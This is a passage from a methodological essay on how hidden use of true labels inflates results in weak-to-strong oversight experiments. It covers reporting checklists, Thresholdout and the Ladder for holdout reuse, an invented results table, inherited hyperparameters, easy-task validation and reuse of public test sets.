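Conferences already require authors to report some of this. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a checklist that covers how authors chose their hyperparameters (reproduced in *STRABLE*, 2026). The conference rejects papers without a completed checklist, but according to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) reproduces a similar form that authors in computational linguistics fill in. It covers the hyperparameter search and whether a reported result is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

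Two recent proposals are more demanding. The checklist in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) includes the candidate settings, the measure used to choose among them, the tie-breaking rule and the number of times the team opened the final test. It treats revisions guided by test results as a warning sign. *RSI-Master* (2026), which sets rules for AI systems that run experiments to improve models, calls for complete lists of trials with timestamps, scores and selection rules.

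A paper on oversight could meet all these requirements and still mislead readers. Its authors could report choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on 500 validation examples and still call the method unsupervised. Asking which labels informed each choice, and whether the intended user would have them, would deal with this problem.

### Reusing a holdout safely

A team that can't afford a new test set for every decision may want to reuse an old one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that controls access to a held-out set. For each model the team submits, Thresholdout works as follows:

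1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points in their experiments, blurred by random noise), report the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the team's models don't overfit the training set, the answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so it remains nearly as useful as a fresh one.

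Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept variables that seemed related to the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate with an ordinary holdout, while Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

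The formal guarantee requires a very large holdout set. If a team wants 100 answers that are all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Giving each of the 100 models its own fresh test set would take about 166,000 examples in total. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiments and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

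Thresholdout also fits oversight experiments poorly because it normally starts from accuracy on a labelled training set. The theorem allows any other estimate in its place, so a weak-to-strong team could use agreement with the weak labels. But students like the earlier imitator agree with their supervisor far more often than they are right, so the gap between agreement and accuracy would exceed the threshold on almost every query and use up some of the budget each time.

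*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler scheme for machine learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a best score of 70% and a margin of 1 point, an entry that scores 70.6% gets "70%" again, while one that scores 71.3% gets "71%". An entrant's reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries they submit, which limits how much they can learn about the labels. Another version sets the margin automatically, using the noise in the difference between the new entry and the best one so far.

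Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On 4,000 yes/no questions, 500 random lists would be enough to score about 58% without any knowledge of the subject. In their simulations, an ordinary leaderboard became less accurate as such entries accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed small. The two methods ranked 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition almost identically, but those entrants had hardly overfitted.

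The usual version of the Ladder assumes each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labelled examples needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine AI agents that share their findings would therefore count as nine accounts, unless they also share a single Ladder.

Both schemes limit score inflation, but neither makes a method label-free. In a second experiment by Dwork and colleagues, 20 of the 10,000 variables really were related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. This is a success in ordinary machine learning, but in an oversight experiment the holdout labels would have helped to decide which variables to keep. Each new step on a Ladder also gives good evidence that the latest method is better than the last, which a user without labels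 would not have. A team that uses either scheme should therefore include the holdout in its label budget.

### A model results table

Researchers can show how much their labels contributed by reporting several versions of the same result. In an invented example, a supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and the team has 200 true labels for selecting or training models and another 2,000 for the final measurement.

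| Version | True labels used before the final test | Score on the 200 labels | Accuracy on the 2,000 fresh questions | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed final step | 0 | not used | 72% | 0.40 |
| Label-free selection, by agreement with weak labels | 0 | not used | 74% | 0.47 |
| Oracle selection | 200 | 81% | 78% | 0.60 |
| Strong model trained only on the 200 labels | 200 | not used | 76% | 0.53 |

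The first three versions come from the same training run, so the extra rows take little extra work. A user without labels can expect 74%, including 2 points from the label-free rule. Oracle selection adds 4 points of hidden supervision on fresh questions. Its score on the 200 labels is 81%, and the remaining 3 points are inflation. If the team reported only the 81%, readers would calculate a PGR of 0.70, but the user would get 0.47.

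The last row shows whether the labels were used well. Oracle selection beats direct training by 2 points, so the weakly labelled data helped. But direct training beats the label-free version, so someone who did have 200 labels should use them.

Differences of 2 points should be interpreted with care. If only one of two models is right on 15% of the 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.9 points. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the models themselves vary, and the team should average all the results. It should also calculate the oracle row last, because if it improves its label-free rule after seeing that row, the new rule has used the labels too.

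The domain adaptation results of Ericsson and colleagues can be read the same way. Averaged over six algorithms and 21 tasks, choosing models with the oracle, which uses target labels, improved on the unadapted model by 6.4 points, but choosing with V-measure gained only 2.8. A developer without target labels would therefore have got less than half the apparent gain.

### Inherited settings and related tasks

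Every experiment draws on earlier labelled work, which supplies default learning rates, standard prompts and the choice of network. Using these defaults is fair if they come from other tasks, but not if they come from the target task. For example, the settings for BERT, a widely used language model, came from an exhaustive search on the labelled development sets of GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers who borrow those settings for a supposedly label-free experiment on GLUE are using the results of that search. They should therefore record the source of their defaults in the label budget.

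A different problem arises when the development tasks resemble the final ones. Suppose a team develops a method on eight sets of multiple-choice exam questions, freezes it and runs it once on four others. This is a fair test of how the method would do on another exam, but weak evidence of how well it would judge whether a program is safe. In the study by Burns and colleagues, the method that worked best on language tasks wasn't the best one for chess. A better design would group the tasks by format and subject and hold out whole groups for the final test. The result would be noisier, since four similar exams may provide little more evidence than one independent test.

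### Validation on easier tasks

Choosing settings or checkpoints by their accuracy on easy questions is fair if people can grade the answers to those questions. The choice may still be bad, because what works best on easy questions may not work well on hard ones.

Validating on easy questions can be particularly misleading when a student has learned to copy its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 96% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. A student that copies it might score 96% and 66%, while a more independent student scores 94% and 78%. Validating on easy questions would favor the student that copies, because copying barely lowers accuracy where the supervisor is nearly always right.

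On development tasks where it also has the hard answers, a team can test whether easy questions are enough to choose a checkpoint. It chooses one using the easy questions, measures it on the hard ones, and compares its score with that of the oracle's choice, the checkpoint selected using the hard answers. If the gap is small on several different tasks, the team has a reason to trust the rule on a new one. An overseer without hard answers can still take the questions that people can grade and sort them by difficulty. If the independent student catches up as the questions get harder, its lower score on the easiest ones is a poor reason to reject it.

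### One public test, reused for years

If a team follows the whole protocol on a benchmark that other researchers have used for years, those researchers' published scores will still have influenced which methods the team considered. No team can log everyone else's evaluations.

Some recent evidence suggests that reusing a test set does little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrasing task. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the same setting did best on both sets. The ranking of the models barely changed. Fregonara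 and colleagues encourage researchers to report such tuning openly.

These results don't carry over to oversight experiments. As in *Winning by Peeking*, both rules used true labels, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from having them. The finding about rankings doesn't carry over either, because using target labels changed which method performed best in the earlier experiment with coloured digits.

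Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured one search at a time, not the effect of many teams reusing the same test set. Evidence on reuse comes from researchers who built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to match the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on the new ImageNet. Roth takes the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of both drops to differences between the old and new images, and point out that the models' ranking stayed the same. But in their own experiments, tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts and left the ranking almost unchanged, so a stable ranking is consistent with either explanation.

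Reusing a public test set could hide supervision even if it didn't inflate scores. A method that became popular because it scored well on the test may really be better at that task, and a new test set for the same task would confirm this. But someone with a different task and no answers would still not know which method to choose. Testing established methods on tasks that nobody used to develop them would help show how much this matters. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest a hidden server that shows only how methods rank. This would reveal less than exact scores, but other teams could still see which method to copy.
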